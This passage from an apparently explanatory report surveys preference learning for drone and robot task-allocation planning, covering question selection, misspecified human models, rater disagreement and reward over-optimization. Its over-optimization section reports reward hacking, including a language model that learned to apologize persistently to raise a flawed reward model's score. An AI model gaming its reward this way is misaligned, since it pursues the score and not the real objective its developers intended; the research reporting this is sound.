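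These results depended on a good model of the builder. Laidlaw and colleagues found that models assuming near-optimal building predicted real people poorly. One such model completed 96% of a house in five minutes, while people completed 42%. The most useful models combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. The blueprint makes the problem easier than it is with a commander, because participants knew exactly what their goal was.

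### Choosing which questions to ask

A staff can shorten the process by asking the planner to make well-chosen comparisons. According to *Improving through Interaction* (2026), a question is good when the software can't confidently predict the answer but the person is sure of it. Suppose again that r is either 3.5 or 4.5. Comparing 12 minutes with 3 risk points separates the two values, but a planner with r = 3.5 sees a difference of only 1.5 minutes. With β = 0.1, this planner gives the right answer 54% of the time. Comparing 120 minutes with 30 points raises this to 82%, provided the planner's exchange rate is the same for large stakes as for small ones.

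As the estimate improves, the most informative questions compare plans that the software rates as equally good, and these are often mediocre. Planners might reasonably stop answering because, as *Improving through Interaction* notes, users then see no progress even though the estimate keeps getting better.

Defresne and colleagues tested chosen questions on a routing problem with five features, including travel time, fuel and the driver's familiarity with the roads. Their method works as follows:

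1. Generate 10,000 random routes in advance, ignoring some constraints.
2. Group the routes by their features.
3. Keep 25 different estimates of the weights. In each of two randomly chosen groups, pick the route with the best combination of a high average score and strong disagreement between the estimates.
4. Ask the decision-maker to compare the two routes, refit all the estimates and return to step 3.

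Preparing the routes in advance means that no solver has to run between questions. For 100 stops, choosing a question took 0.05 seconds, while an earlier method that calls a solver each time hit the five-minute time limit. With 10 stops, the new method needed 20 questions to bring the average shortfall below 10%, while the earlier one needed 66. Its average shortfall after 100 questions was 0.5%. Without the grouping, 98.3% of the questions compared two similar routes, and the final shortfall was 13.5%. The 20 decision-makers were simulated and answered according to the same Bradley-Terry formula that the method assumes, with an option to be indifferent, so real planners would probably need more questions.

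Other methods use each answer to cut away part of the set of possible weights, much as the cutting-plane method does. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) is one example. Such methods usually assume that people answer without error, as *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) notes, so one careless answer can permanently remove the true weights.

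*CRED* (2026) designs new environments as well as new pairs of robot paths for people to compare, so its questions can cover trade-offs absent from the original setting. Its 25 participants answered six questions per task and found them less mentally demanding than questions from the alternative methods. But the instructions told participants what to value, so the experiment didn't test whether questions can uncover preferences that people haven't already formed. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) asks about a feature that earlier evidence left open. Some participants in its user study first read an explanation naming that feature. A planner who knows that a question is about radio contact can at least avoid answering as if it were about fuel.

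Pinning down every weight may be wasteful. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) evaluates the learned behaviour and ignores the error in the weights. Its method has the user compare the two solutions for which a mistake would be worst, which suits staff who care about r only when it changes a plan.

### How wrong can the model of the person be?

More data does not correct a wrong model of the chooser. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a guarantee for demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about the objective, in which part of the error shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and the rest is a bias that more demonstrations cannot remove. Unless the analyst has also fixed one of the weights, an error in β alone is less serious because it only rescales the reward.

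RLHF usually treats β as a constant, which amounts to assuming raters' mistakes are random. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less. A drone staff could similarly give less weight to plans made in the ten minutes before a deadline. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning to act well, such as newly trained planners. It finds that knowing they will improve is not enough to recover all their preferences, because they may reveal too little about the options they learn to avoid.

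How much a small error matters is disputed. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one result on each side in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The negative result is that, for any problem with continuous actions and any set of records, there is a way of deciding that is almost identical to the assumed one but makes the squared error in the inferred reward exceed half the largest possible value. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the records, a pattern Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

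Their good news is a bound:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person.

The error on the right-hand side of the bound measures how much the real and assumed probabilities of actions differ, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The number c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the weights change. If the bound holds, a more accurate model of how people choose reliably leads to more accurate weights. In experiments on grid worlds and a moon-landing game, including one with human demonstrations, small modelling errors did not cause large errors in the reward.

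The earlier analysis by Skalse and Abate was more pessimistic, finding that very mild errors can be very damaging. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume more. Their bound requires the data to single out one reward and c to be above zero for every action in every situation. A choice between two drone plans can meet these conditions when r is the only unknown, but not when several weights are unknown, because some combinations of changes to the weights leave the difference between the plans unchanged. A staff with seven weights and 70 plans therefore shouldn't assume that the bound applies.

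In simulations, *Human irrationality* found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm than any differences between the kinds did. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that an incorrect account of a person's aims may still be good enough to imitate that person.

### Raters who disagree

Raters differ for reasons that the data don't record, such as their values, expertise or attention. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls these reasons *hidden context* and proves that Bradley-Terry fitting combines the raters' preferences by *Borda count*, a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates the result for unlimited data and a reward model that can score every option separately. In that case, the fitted model ranks options by how often they would beat a randomly drawn alternative.

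For example, suppose 55 raters with r = 1.5 and 45 with r = 3.2 compare the three plans from earlier, and each rater always picks the plan with the lower score.

| Plan | Score at r = 1.5 | Score at r = 3.2 | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 35 | 52 | 55% |
| Middle | 40 | 50.2 | 72.5% |
| Safe | 48 | 51.4 | 22.5% |

The reward model ranks the middle plan first, although a majority prefers the fast one. The majority's preference is also stronger, since the middle plan is 5 minutes worse for each of those 55 raters, while the fast plan is only 1.8 minutes worse for each of the other 45. The middle plan ranks first because everyone prefers it to the safe plan. If raters had never seen the safe plan, the fast one would have ranked first. The ranking of two plans can thus depend on which other plans were in the comparisons.

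The choice of which raters to count also affects the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined ratings of harmful content and found that inconsistent raters were systematically more lenient than consistent ones, so their inconsistency does not simply average out as noise would. In one simulation with few raters per item, using only the consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent ones changed it on 11.

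People may also answer strategically once they know software learns from them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) discusses a proposal by Kleine Buening and colleagues to fit each rater separately and take the median, which is harder to manipulate than the average. Suppose three planners have rates of 1.5, 4 and 4.5. If the third plans as if their rate were 9, the average rises from 3.33 to 4.83, but the median stays at 4. A small staff could easily adopt this rule because it knows who made each plan.

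### Optimizing a learned reward too hard

A reward model can predict raters' choices well and still be a poor target for training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to favour answers containing apologies. During training, the language model began to apologize persistently, its scores rose, and the training run collapsed.

Researchers measure this *over-optimization* by scoring the same answers with the learned reward model and with a separate, more trusted one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the best-known experiments, by Gao and colleagues. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, the learned reward model's score diverged from the trusted score. Eventually, more optimization harms the real objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era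 of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the last. Some newer reward models that reason before scoring did better on validation tests but often lost this advantage when developers optimized against them.

Aouad and colleagues offer a simple explanation for the shape of these curves. They treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of truth, trained smaller reward models on its judgments, and fitted a new formula for how true performance changes as optimization increases. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation. They compare the process to picking the best of many random candidates using noisy comparisons.

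A simpler version of that idea applies to plans. Suppose each plan's true quality and the error in its score are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one unit. On average, the highest-scoring of 10 plans appears 2.2 units better than the average plan but is really 1.1 units better. With 1,000 plans, it appears 4.6 units better and is really 2.3 units better. The chosen plan is better than before, but its score overstates its quality by about twice as much. True quality would fall only if the errors were worse than this, for instance because the highest-scoring plans shared a flaw.

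Planning software faces this problem from the start. Developers can train a language model for less time or penalize it for moving too far from its original behaviour, but a solver goes straight to the plan with the best score. If the score contains the right features, an error in r can only produce the wrong balance between time and risk. A missing feature, such as radio contact in the earlier example, is more dangerous, because a solver that searches every route will find the valleys that planners have always avoided. The staff could limit the solver to plans that resemble past ones, as developers do with language models, but they would also miss improvements that nobody had tried.

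### What researchers have tried on task allocation

Most of these methods come from work with a single robot or language model. Shi and Sukhatme describe the multi-robot versions of inverse reinforcement learning as still at an early stage. Shi and colleagues also note that preference learning in robotics typically concerns one task that a robot will repeat many times, such as picking up objects, whereas supervisors of robot teams face changing missions.

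Of the kinds of evidence used in this field, researchers have developed corrections the furthest, through the two multi-robot methods described earlier, but only with simulated supervisors. *Spatiotemporal Attention-Augmented Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Task Allocation* (2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning to allocation itself. *Meta Preference Learning for Fast User Adaptation in Human-Supervisory Multi-Robot Deployments* (2021) addresses the shortage of data by training a network on many users' preferences so that it can adapt to a new supervisor with little feedback. The closest test of choosing which questions to ask is the routing study by Defresne and colleagues, which planned one vehicle's route and did not cover dividing work between vehicles.

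None of the studies of inverse reward design or assistance games discussed here assigned vehicles to tasks. Inverse reward design looks easier to try, because many staffs already have weights in a manual and a record of the exercises those weights were chosen for. An assistance game would need a model of how planners respond to proposals, and the Minecraft results suggest building that model from recorded sessions with real planners.
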